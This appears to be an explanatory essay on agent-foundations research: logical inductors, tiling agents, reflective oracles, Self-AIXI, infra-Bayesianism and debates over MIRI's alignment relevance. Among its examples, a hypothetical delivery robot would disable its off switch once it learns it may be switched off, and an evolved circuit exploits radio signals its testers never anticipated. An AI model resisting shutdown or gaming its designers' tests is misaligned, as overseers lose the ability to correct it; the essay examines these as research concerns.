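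Here Eₙ is the value the inductor expects on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false. P_f(n)(φₙ) is the price of φₙ on the later day, f(n). Ind is 0 if that price is at or below pₙ, and it rises steadily to 1 over a narrow range of prices above pₙ. The sign ≳ means the left side can be smaller than the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, conditional on its later probability for a claim being above 80%, the inductor now assigns the claim a probability of at least about 80%.

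Suppose an inductor thinks tomorrow's price for a claim is equally likely to be 90 or 30 cents. If it trusts those prices, the chance that tomorrow's price is high and the claim is true is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. With a threshold of 0.8, the right side is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, so the inequality holds. If the inductor thought that claims priced at 90 cents were true only half the time, the left side would be 0.25 and the inequality would fail. A trader could profit from repeated mistakes of this kind. A related theorem implies that today's price should be close to the expected later price, which is 60 cents here.

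Ind must rise gradually because some sentences refer to their own prices, such as "tomorrow my price will be at most 50 cents". If an inductor supposed that tomorrow's price would be above 50 cents, this sentence would be false, so the inductor could not consider it at least 50% likely. The theorem still holds because such prices end up so close to 50 cents that Ind is nearly zero.

An agent needs much more than this to trust a successor's actions. The theorem describes one inductor's trust in its own later prices, but a successor may run different code and have different goals. Accurate beliefs don't ensure shared goals, since a burglar and a homeowner can have equally accurate beliefs about when the house will be empty. Even if the goals are the same, the agent has to compare what its successor will do with what would happen under another design, so it needs a theory of counterfactuals.

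Like the other theorems about logical inductors, this one allows any finite number of mistakes, but an agent that approves one disastrous successor may not get another chance.

### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A design tiles if each version of the agent trusts the later ones. They note that although Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, he did not prove that any design tiles.

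Many ordinary ways of making decisions do not tile, meaning that an agent using them may prefer a successor that decides differently. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads gains $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself to pay.

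An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays, because it takes the action it would have committed to before learning how the coin landed. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to every possible observation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it thinks. The agent could then achieve anything it could gain by rewriting itself by choosing the same behavior directly, so it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.

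In another version, the agent makes one choice at a time. Someone asks it to choose a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that it chooses green in the other round is below one in three, red looks better. It can therefore end up with $5, and it would gain from rewriting itself to choose green both times.

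The paper's main theorem assumes there are no such traps. It also assumes that each rewrite changes only one later response and doesn't set off another rewrite. The agent knows that it will choose its later actions by the same rule, but not which actions it will take. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best option. Suppose instead that the best later action is worth 8 points, but the agent thinks there is an even chance that its later self will choose one worth 4. It then values the later choice at 6, so a rewrite that forces the better action looks like a gain of 2. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that the assumption nearly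 defeats the purpose of reasoning about a successor whose moves one can't predict.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken this assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε points, and the other assumptions hold, then no rewrite can look more than ε points better. The paper's agent learns from repeated decisions, so its average error shrinks to zero. The argument still needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices relate to one another or a requirement that the agent keep exploring.

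Demski and colleagues would like to replace their ideal reasoner with a logical inductor, but updatelessness and logical induction don't fit together easily. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, which in an inductor can be almost anything. The agent should also treat the results of its own thinking as something like observations, and it is unclear how to define these. In a later paper (2025), Demski dropped the assumption that rewrites are a special class of actions that always work as intended, and instead allowed any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

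### From an agent's successor to a human's AI

Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) explains why Demski lost interest in the Löbian approach, which requires an agent to prove that each action is safe. To Demski, probabilistic results seem strong enough to be useful, and their solutions look less suspicious than the tricks that get around Löb's theorem. Demski also thinks maximizing expected value better describes how agents act. Demski would rather have researchers prove that the whole system has certain safety properties and would preserve them, and then check what happens if the assumptions are slightly wrong. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents.

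Sam Eisenstat already had a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. But Demski thought that researchers could solve this whole area without learning much about when people can trust an AI. The results mainly concern an AI trusting another AI when somebody has completely specified its values.

More recently, Demski has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and has begun to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The model has two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI. Demski asks when one should trust the other, a question that no theorem yet answers.

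The self-trust theorem concerns a single inductor, so it does not answer this question either. The human inductor can learn how reliable the AI's inductor is on predictions that people can later check. But some claims may never be settled, and two inductors that use the same axioms can, even in the limit, assign different probabilities to a claim those axioms leave open. A good record on checkable claims is also weaker evidence when it comes from an intelligent agent because, as Demski points out, such agents can break patterns that otherwise seem reliable, often deliberately.

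## Can a reasoner's model of the world include the reasoner?

A Bayesian agent can learn about a successor, a rival or itself only if one of its hypotheses contains that agent. AIXI, the ideal agent that treats every program as a possible environment, has no hypothesis that contains another AIXI.

A Solomonoff predictor's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, with estimates that never fall. The weighted mixture of all these environments belongs to the same class, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), so the predictor appears among its own hypotheses. AIXI does not appear among its own, because it also has to choose actions. Suppose that after a long calculation, the estimated value of pressing the left button is 0.50 and that of pressing the right one is 0.49. More computing could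 reverse the order, and in general no program can tell when the estimates have stopped changing. Even a version of AIXI that accepts nearly the best action needs estimates that can both rise and fall before they settle, rather than only rise.

Experience cannot repair the omission, because under Bayes' theorem a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero.

### When two such agents meet

If two AIXI agents play a game, each is part of the other's environment, but neither has a hypothesis that includes the other. The guarantee that a Solomonoff predictor makes only a limited number of bad predictions therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that the true source of the data is among the predictor's hypotheses.

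Game theorists ran into the same difficulty with ordinary players. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and always choose what looks best given their beliefs about one another. They assumed that each player gives positive probability to what the others actually do, a condition they called a grain of truth. They proved that such players learn to predict one another, and that their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

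The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best reply to any belief a player might have about which strategies in the class the others are using. Some small classes have this property. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class contains, for each round t, the strategy "cooperate until round t, then defect, but defect forever as soon as the other player does". A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 does best to start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class.

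The condition is harder to satisfy for larger classes. If player 1's best reply is missing, we can add it, but player 2 must then consider a new strategy, and player 2's best reply may change to one that is also missing. Adding that one changes player 1's best reply again. Including every strategy does not work either, because there are too many to give each a positive probability. Theorems published between 1997 and 2005 suggested that no rich class could satisfy the condition.

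### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not settle by itself. The best-known oracle determines whether any ordinary program halts. It can't do this for programs that consult it. Those programs require a stronger oracle, programs that consult the stronger oracle require a still stronger one, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult that same oracle.

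The programs can toss coins. Let T be a program that outputs 0 or 1, or runs forever, and let P(1) and P(0) be its probabilities of giving each output on some input. A query consists of T, the input and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle is reflective if, for every program and input, there is a number q with

P(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − P(0)

such that the oracle always answers yes when p < q and always answers no when p > q. When p = q, it may answer at random.

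If T always halts, q is its probability of outputting 1. If T outputs 1 with probability 30%, outputs 0 with probability 50% and otherwise runs forever, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle treats such a program as if it always gave an answer, and the definition does not specify how to divide the remaining 20% between 1 and 0.

The contrary program, which does the opposite of what a predictor predicts, can now query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if the oracle returns no. Let r be the probability that the oracle returns yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability q = 1 − r.

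- If r is 1, then q is 0, and the oracle should have said no.
- If r is 0, then q is 1, and the oracle should have said yes.
- If r is anything in between, the oracle is answering at random, which it may do only when q is exactly 1/2. So r is 1/2.

The oracle therefore answers by flipping a fair coin, so the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often. The program can narrow down q by asking about other thresholds, halving the range each time, but the oracle never gives it an exact value to contradict.

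### Matching pennies

Suppose two programs play a game in which each shows one side of a coin. The first wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, they would never finish, but each can query a reflective oracle about the other's program without running it.

Let x be the probability that the first player shows heads, and y the probability that the second does. The first player asks whether y is greater than 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes. The second asks whether x is greater than 1/2 and shows tails if the answer is yes.

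- Suppose y is above 1/2. The first player always shows heads, so x is 1. The second player then always shows tails, so y is 0, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose y is below 1/2. The first player always shows tails, so x is 0. The second player then always shows heads, so y is 1, another contradiction.

So y must be 1/2, and by the same reasoning x must be 1/2. These probabilities are the game's only Nash equilibrium: each player wins half the time and cannot do better by changing strategy. Neither program contains an instruction to randomize. The randomness comes from the oracle, which breaks the tie when heads and tails are worth the same to a player.

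The method extends to other games with payoffs between 0 and 1. To compare two actions worth V and W, a player constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V − W)/2 and asks whether that probability is above 1/2.

Some games have several consistent solutions. If both players win by matching, they can both show heads, both show tails, or both toss fair coins, and different reflective oracles give different solutions. Players who share an oracle reach the same solution. If they used different oracles, one might show heads and the other tails, each expecting a match.

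### What the proofs cover

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, proved that they exist, and applied them to games played once. Their proof used a fixed-point argument and did not show how to find such an oracle. Further work that year extended the idea to agents that act over many steps, with a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments containing other agents of its kind.

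In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can make guesses about the oracle's answers that eventually settle on the right ones. They also gave the first solution to the grain of truth problem for a rich class of strategies. But their convergence result covered agents that deliberately explore, and they did not fully prove a solution for the purely Bayesian players that Kalai and Lehrer had studied.

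Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues filled this gap in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). Their class contains every strategy a program with access to a shared reflective oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. They prove that the class also contains a mixture that gives weight to all its members, and a best reply to that mixture. Two results follow about what happens when agents using strategies from this class play one another.

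The first result covers a known game that the players repeat forever, seeing all of one another's moves. Each player starts with the mixture as its belief about each opponent and always plays a best reply. For any margin ε > 0, their play from some point on closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

The second covers any computable game with any number of players, even if the game never repeats and the players don't know the rules or, at first, that other players exist. A purely Bayesian player that thinks an action is too dangerous to try may never find out that it is safe, so the players use Thompson sampling. Each picks one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as well as possible for that environment for a while, and then picks again. The probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the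 best reply approaches 1. Since some reflective oracle is limit-computable, these strategies can be limit-computable too.

The first result is surprising because players who maximize expected payoff never need to randomize, yet their play in repeated matching pennies approaches 50–50 if they care little about later rounds. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that this fails if each payoff changes by a tiny random amount. Heads and tails are then almost never worth exactly the same, so each player picks the better one, and an opponent who could predict that choice would exploit it.

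Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow such arbitrary changes. The oracle also determines how to complete the probabilities of programs that never halt, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make heads and tails exactly equal. This reconciles the two theorems, but it makes the players' randomness depend on ties the oracle creates. A real agent with slightly wrong estimates would have no reason to expect a tie.

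### An agent that predicts its own choices

AIXI evaluates an action by assuming it will choose as well as possible at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its later choices from its beliefs about which policy it is running. It updates these beliefs as it observes its own actions, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward under those predictions.

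For example, a left-hand door gives 5 points, and a right-hand door leads to a choice between 8 points and 2. AIXI values the right-hand door at 8. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 40% probability to picking the 8, it values the right-hand door at 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 and goes left. At 60%, it values the door at 5.6 and goes right.

Catt and colleagues showed that Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI under certain assumptions. One is that the class of policies Self-AIXI considers includes the one it is running, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using a reflective oracle. Self-AIXI's model of itself then includes its own policy, so its beliefs about itself can be consistent.

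This is not enough to make Self-AIXI choose well. In the example, it would pick the 8 if it ever went through the right-hand door, but if it always goes left, it may never see itself pick the 8. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can last forever, both for Self-AIXI and for any similar agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead before relying on its self-model. For every such agent, there is a computable environment, and a way of measuring the length of programs, for which the agent's behavior never approaches the best policy, even though its hypotheses include the truth. This result disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the remaining assumption would hold for all reasonable classes.

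### An agent that learns about the world from its own actions

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two by making each of their agent's hypotheses a "universe", a program that generates both the agent's observations and its actions. The agent's own choices are then evidence about everything else in the universe, including other agents that may resemble it.

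In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly without knowing that they are identical. The payoffs in each round are the same as before: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. The agents care only about the current round. Let c be an agent's probability that the other player is its copy, and q the probability that an unrelated player would cooperate. Its expected payoffs are

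cooperate: 2[c + (1 − c)q]

defect: 1 + 2(1 − c)q

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates when it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

Suppose each agent starts at 25%, so both defect. Suppose also that, by weight, half of the strategies it considers for an unrelated player would defect in the first round, and a quarter would defect in both of the first two. A copy was certain to match the agent's move, so after one round c rises to

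0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%,

and after two rounds it is 57%. Both agents cooperate from the third round on. With a weaker starting belief, they may never do so. If each started at 15%, and a fifth of the weight were on strategies that defect forever against a defector, c would never rise above 47%.

Meulemans and colleagues argue for the stronger belief on grounds of simplicity. Describing two copies of a program takes about half as much text as describing two unrelated programs of the same size, so an agent that favors simple universes should take the possibility of copies seriously. They also prove that a Solomonoff-style prior always links an agent's policy to its environment to some extent.

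The agents in this example use evidential decision theory: they treat their own action as evidence about what the other player is doing, although it has no effect on the other player. Under causal decision theory, they would treat the other player's action as fixed and defect. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it lets agents cooperate in this way, so the example shows what follows from the rule but doesn't show that the rule is right.

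Their agents never divide by zero in the five-and-ten problem because their beliefs give every action a positive probability, but their estimates for the actions they avoid can still be wrong. The main theorem for repeated games is that the agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs fit what happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would have happened if the agents had acted differently.

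To include such agents among their own hypotheses, the paper uses either a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The new device answers questions about the predictions of a single mixture of programs, all of which can consult the device. It leaves out the probability that programs never halt, whereas a reflective oracle divides that probability arbitrarily. But with the new device, all the agents must start with the same weights on programs, and each can consult it only a limited number of times before acting, so they have to approximate their plans.

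### What the oracle assumes away

According to Demski in *Seeking Collaborators*, reflective oracles let Bayesian agents represent themselves and others like them. They do this through a kind of "prophecy", in which a computation can look ahead to the result of any other computation, including itself. Demski sees no sign that our universe permits this. An agent with an oracle could also easily trust its successor, because it could foresee in detail how the successor would behave. The oracle therefore leaves unsolved the problem of Vingean reflection, in which an agent must decide whether to trust a successor without such foresight.

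The limit-computability results partly answer this objection. The first proof that reflective oracles exist left open whether any program could compute an oracle's answers, even a program allowed to revise its guesses forever. The later results show that some reflective oracles can be computed this way, so these agents are no further from ordinary computation than many other idealizations.

The results do not show what an agent should do when it has to act before the guesses settle. It could use its latest guesses, but the equilibrium theorems describe agents that use the final answers. Two agents that stopped computing at different times might also have guesses that contradict each other, as if they were using different oracles. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable when a single agent reasons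 about itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

A logical inductor doesn't need this foresight, but its guarantees hold only in the limit, with no general bound on how long they take. So neither theory specifies how well an agent should understand itself after a given amount of computation.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, does not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the world may follow any distribution in the set. The agent chooses the policy whose worst expected payoff over the set is highest.

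A small agent can then hold a true hypothesis about a world too large for it to model. For example, it might know that every second bit in a stream is 0 but not know what produces the other bits, which could come from an agent more complex than itself. An ordinary Bayesian's list of distributions may not include the correct one. The set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0 does include it, whatever produces the other bits.

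Suppose an agent can either take 4.5 points for certain or guess whether a hidden coin is heads or tails and win 10 points if it is right. The agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 70%.

- Naming heads has a worst expected payoff of 4 points, when the chance of heads is 40%.
- Naming tails has a worst expected payoff of 3 points, when the chance of heads is 70%.
- Tossing its own fair coin to decide what to name gives 5 points on average, whatever the chance of heads.

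The agent tosses its coin. A Bayesian who settled on 55% as the chance of heads would name heads and expect 5.5 points, but would average only 4 if the true chance were 40%. Randomizing is strictly better here than naming either side, whereas the players in matching pennies with a reflective oracle randomized only because their options were exactly tied. This advantage depends on whatever controls the hidden coin not being able to foresee the agent's toss.

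If the agent learned from an observation only by applying Bayes' theorem to each distribution in its set, it could reject a plan that it had good reason to make. The infra-Bayesian update also tracks what the agent would have gained under each distribution if the observation had turned out differently, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

The main drawback of this approach is that it makes the agent cautious. If the set includes a world in which every action leads to the same disaster, all policies have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The designer therefore has to decide which possibilities to leave out, or give the agent several narrower sets and let it learn which one fits. Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't specify how confident an agent should be about the result of a calculation it hasn't finished.

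In 2025 Appel and Kosoy studied how quickly an agent can learn which of several such sets describes its world. They derived bounds on its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than an agent that knew the right set from the start. The bounds hold even if the distribution changes within that set in response to the agent's past actions. Appel and Kosoy measure learning by the number of decisions and do not limit the computation each decision requires.

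## Why would these gaps matter for aligning AI?

Researchers at MIRI hoped that a theory of good reasoning would help people align AI systems, or get them to do what people intend, much as probability theory has helped people design systems that learn from data. Nobody at MIRI proposed to build an AI that runs logical induction or consults a reflective oracle. Soares pointed out in MIRI's 2015 essay that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not search every line of play. That search, which Shannon had described, is impossible in practice, but Deep Blue's programmers still needed the concepts behind it.

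Soares thought that neural network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory, but would have struggled to say when their methods work or fail. For example, someone without the concept of a prior can't check whether a system has given some possibility a starting probability of zero. Researchers could find AIXI's blind spot for worlds that contain another AIXI because they had an exact description of its beliefs.

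MIRI's researchers gave several arguments that a theory of reasoning about computations would be similarly useful for safety. The arguments have different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

### Testing a system more capable than its testers

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the program's solutions did not use the capacitors that a human designer would consider essential. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the researchers had first tested their program on a simulated board with every feature they thought relevant, they would probably have left out radio waves, and the tests would not have shown what the program could do on a real board.

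Soares argued from this case that testing is essential but not sufficient. Tests cover only what the designers thought of, and a powerful search finds solutions beyond that. If the system is more capable than its testers, a failure after release may also be impossible to undo. The designers therefore need to understand how the system searches and why it should find only acceptable solutions. A capable system will constantly judge plans and programs it has not worked through to the end, so understanding it includes understanding how it makes those judgments.

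Soares was concerned about early decisions that look small and later prove very hard to fix, but did not think that an AI had to be free of bugs. Soares compared such decisions to one made in the early 1970s, when the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs still have security holes as a result.

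One commenter on the 2015 essay suggested testing safety long before an AI is superintelligent. Researchers could start with a hundred childlike AIs and let the safest designs spread as the population became more capable. Daniel Dewey, who led the Open Philanthropy Project's work on technical AI safety, similarly argued in 2017 that if a lack of theory leads to many unforeseen failures, some will probably appear in weaker systems, where researchers can learn from them. He accepted that other failures might appear only in a system that is already very powerful. Nobody could say how common those failures would be.

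### Faults in the ideal

Soares thought that heuristics that approximate an unsound ideal would probably not work well either. This assumes that we know which ideal a heuristic approximates, and that the approximation is close enough to keep the ideal's faults.

Sometimes both assumptions hold. A program that imitates AIXI by considering only short, fast programs as possible worlds has no hypothesis large enough to contain itself, so it shares AIXI's inability to represent itself as part of the world. But studying an ideal can also reveal faults that real systems lack. At Troll Bridge, the agent that reasons about proofs fails where an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can succeed. An approximation can also have faults that studying the ideal would miss. Q-learning, the reviewer's example of a method that needed correcting, overestimates because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates,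 which would not be a problem if the estimates were exact.

The narrower claim that designers should know what makes self-reference reliable is easier to defend. Soares accepted that there were many good reasons to think the problem might not need solving yet, but he did not think the use of heuristics was one of them.

### Safeguards that depend on a mistake

Errors in its own reasoning make an AI worse at whatever it is trying to do, so a capable AI has a reason to correct them. Soares concluded that if a system is safe only because it reasons badly in some respect, its designers can't count on it to stay safe.

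Suppose designers want a delivery robot to leave its off switch alone, so they give it the false belief that nobody will ever press the switch. The robot would lose 2 points by disabling the switch and 100 points by being switched off. While it holds the false belief, it has no reason to disable the switch. If it learns that the chance of being switched off is 10%, it expects to lose 10 points by leaving the switch alone, so disabling it looks worthwhile. A theory of good reasoning could help designers see which safeguards depend on mistakes like this one.

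One reviewer guessed that MIRI had a stronger version of the argument in mind. In that version, self-modifying agents end up conforming to the correct theory of reasoning with limited resources, so it is safer to start with agents that already do. Soares found that scenario fairly plausible but did not rank it high among his concerns.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) challenges part of this picture. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so, because it would have the same reason as humans to fear a more capable system, even an improved version of itself. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI that fails to recognise the danger or one that has solved the alignment problem. The objection counts more against the reviewer's version than against Soares's, because the robot in the example only has to learn a fact about its off switch, which doesn't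 require becoming a more capable system.

### Choosing an action as a calculation

Soares's main reason for caring about these problems was more general. To choose well, an AI has to find an action that would make the universe turn out well. Even an AI that knew the laws of physics and the exact state of the world could not calculate how good the universe would be after every action, so it would have to estimate the results of calculations it hadn't finished. In this sense, Soares wrote, the whole AI problem is a problem of logical uncertainty.

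The AI needs a theory of logical uncertainty to estimate f, and a theory of counterfactuals to define "if the AI took action a" for a program that will in fact take only one action. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either correctly, even in principle.

A reviewer thought that progress on counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty, but not the other way round. Soares replied that logical uncertainty had to come first, because a general account of how identical programs should reason in a prisoner's dilemma needs a way to assign probabilities to statements that may be logically impossible.

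The description fits every program that makes choices, including chess programs that choose very well without a general theory of logical uncertainty. So the gaps concern all agents, but this alone doesn't show that leaving them open is dangerous.

### Reasoning that no designer wrote

In early 2017, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor suggested a possible link between these gaps and AI alignment. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described her account of what motivated this research as a follow-up to an exchange about why MIRI and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different directions.

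Taylor distinguished the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning that arises inside its trained parts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, explores possible moves with a search method that its designers understand. It also uses a neural network to suggest moves, and they did not write whatever reasoning goes on inside that network. The argument then runs as follows:

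1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the course of history will be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI development continues as usual, this ability will not be in the part that the designers understand.
3. It will therefore arise in a part that they don't understand.
4. Reasoning that arises this way will come with a more or less arbitrary goal, which will conflict with human interests.
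5. The result will be a catastrophe.

MIRI proposed discovering the principles of good reasoning and building AI on them, so that the most capable reasoning happens where designers can see it. Designers would still have to give the AI the right goal. Taylor also described alternatives. People could do the planning themselves and use more limited AIs as tools, or the part that designers understand might stay in control, as Taylor thought it did in AlphaGo. Christiano's program was meant to align systems even if their best reasoning happened in parts that nobody understood.

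Taylor acknowledged weaknesses in the argument. AlphaGo's search method already handles a small part of logical uncertainty without a full theory, and this had caused no trouble so far. Taylor also thought that MIRI chose particular problems, such as decision theory, mostly because of intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

Soares feared that people could build a highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and that it would then be much harder to align. Soares would have been less worried if building one required that understanding.

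How much theory would be enough depends on what people plan to do with it. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that supporters of the research had made four cases for it, often without specifying which one they meant. The most modest is that the research has some value for safety. The second is that researchers are too confused about agents to align one, and that any reduction in this confusion helps, even without a precise theory. The third requires a theory precise enough to build at least one advanced AI that its designers understand. The fourth requires a theory that can roughly predict how any AI will behave, including one produced by training methods nobody understands. MIRI's answer to Taylor's argument needs only one AI that its designers understand, but it works only if the people who build the first powerful systems choose that design.

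### The 2016 review

Before deciding how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked it for its most noteworthy recent results and received five:

- Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on reflection in the theorem prover HOL
- *Inductive Coherence*
- the paper on learning from delayed answers
- an unfinished draft by Kosoy on optimal estimators
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up

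Twelve people reviewed the papers: four technical advisers to the funder (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Only Christiano and Dewey assessed logical induction, because MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. The published reviews cover the first three papers and do not identify the reviewers.

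MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative. Besides the reviewers' doubts about heuristics, long-run guarantees and running times, covered in earlier sections, one external reviewer found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it. An adviser expected stronger results from studying a real system such as AlphaGo, which also assigns probabilities to claims it can't prove, in its case that it will win from a given position. Another adviser objected to MIRI's effort to give a reasoner the right set of hypotheses, preferring to assume that designers will get something wrong and to make systems that can withstand the mistake.

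The reviewers took unfamiliar work seriously. The external reviewer of the HOL paper called it an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. One adviser thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. Another shared Christiano's skepticism about self-trust in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, but added that anyone who considered the question settled had probably not engaged with the argument in favor. A reviewer of the paper on delayed answers saw little progress in it, but accepted that systems people understand better in theory are likely to be safer and considered this a relatively good reason to study logical uncertainty.

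Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to one to three years of work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. It also tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might fund. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, partly because it was unsure of its assessment.

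Before seeing the reviews, Soares wrote down predictions of how they would turn out. Soares thought external reviewers would most likely find each of the three published papers "meh", with probabilities of 57% to 65%. The HOL paper got only a 10% chance of a good reception, but of the three, it most impressed its external reviewer. Soares also expected to be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result on delayed answers incorrect, but one reviewer found gaps in its proof.

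MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If negative reviews were equally likely either way, they should not change anyone's opinion of that progress. The warm reception of the HOL paper suggests that they were not equally likely. But most of the reviewers had not seen logical induction, and Soares told several of them that the papers on inductive coherence and delayed answers mattered mainly because they led to it.

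Later evidence partly supported Soares. In 2017 a highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety reviewed logical induction very positively. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), this review was a large part of the reason for a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

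### Dewey's estimate

In 2017, Dewey published a personal assessment of MIRI's research after spending about 100 hours studying it for the 2016 decision. Dewey agreed that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfying descriptions of how an AI should reason. Dewey also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of it that made them confident it was aligned.

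Dewey and Soares disagreed about whether this research would help align AI. Dewey thought there was a roughly 25% chance that it would apply to advanced AI systems, and knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but Dewey considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because the field already used its main ingredients, and that the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon was a better guide to what basic theory can do.

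Dewey also counted AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm as evidence against the research, but not decisive evidence, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, even though Dewey was fairly sure that work was a significant step forward for philosophy.

Given both doubts, Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that the research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place. Dewey then lowered the figure to about 10% because training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising. Such an AI would not need to understand human values perfectly, since, as Christiano had argued, even a vague understanding of people is enough to tell that they would not approve of being killed. But Dewey admitted that little work had been done on this approach,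 and that a theory of logical uncertainty might be needed to make it reliable.

Dewey still favored funding some of MIRI's research. Ten percent is not negligible when the stakes are so high, and few other funders would support the work.

### Where the two sides part

Neither Soares nor the reviewers expected the designers of the first smarter-than-human AI to have a principled understanding of how it reasons. Soares thought most of the disagreement was about how hard it would be to align such a system without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people build first.

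Dewey and Soares both wanted good reasons to trust an AI before anyone relied on it. Dewey thought people could get them by checking that humans would endorse each step of the AI's reasoning. Soares thought designers needed to know how the system's reasoning worked and how it connected to the designers' goals, and that this would be very hard to add late in development. By 2017, nobody had tried either approach on a system more capable than its designers.

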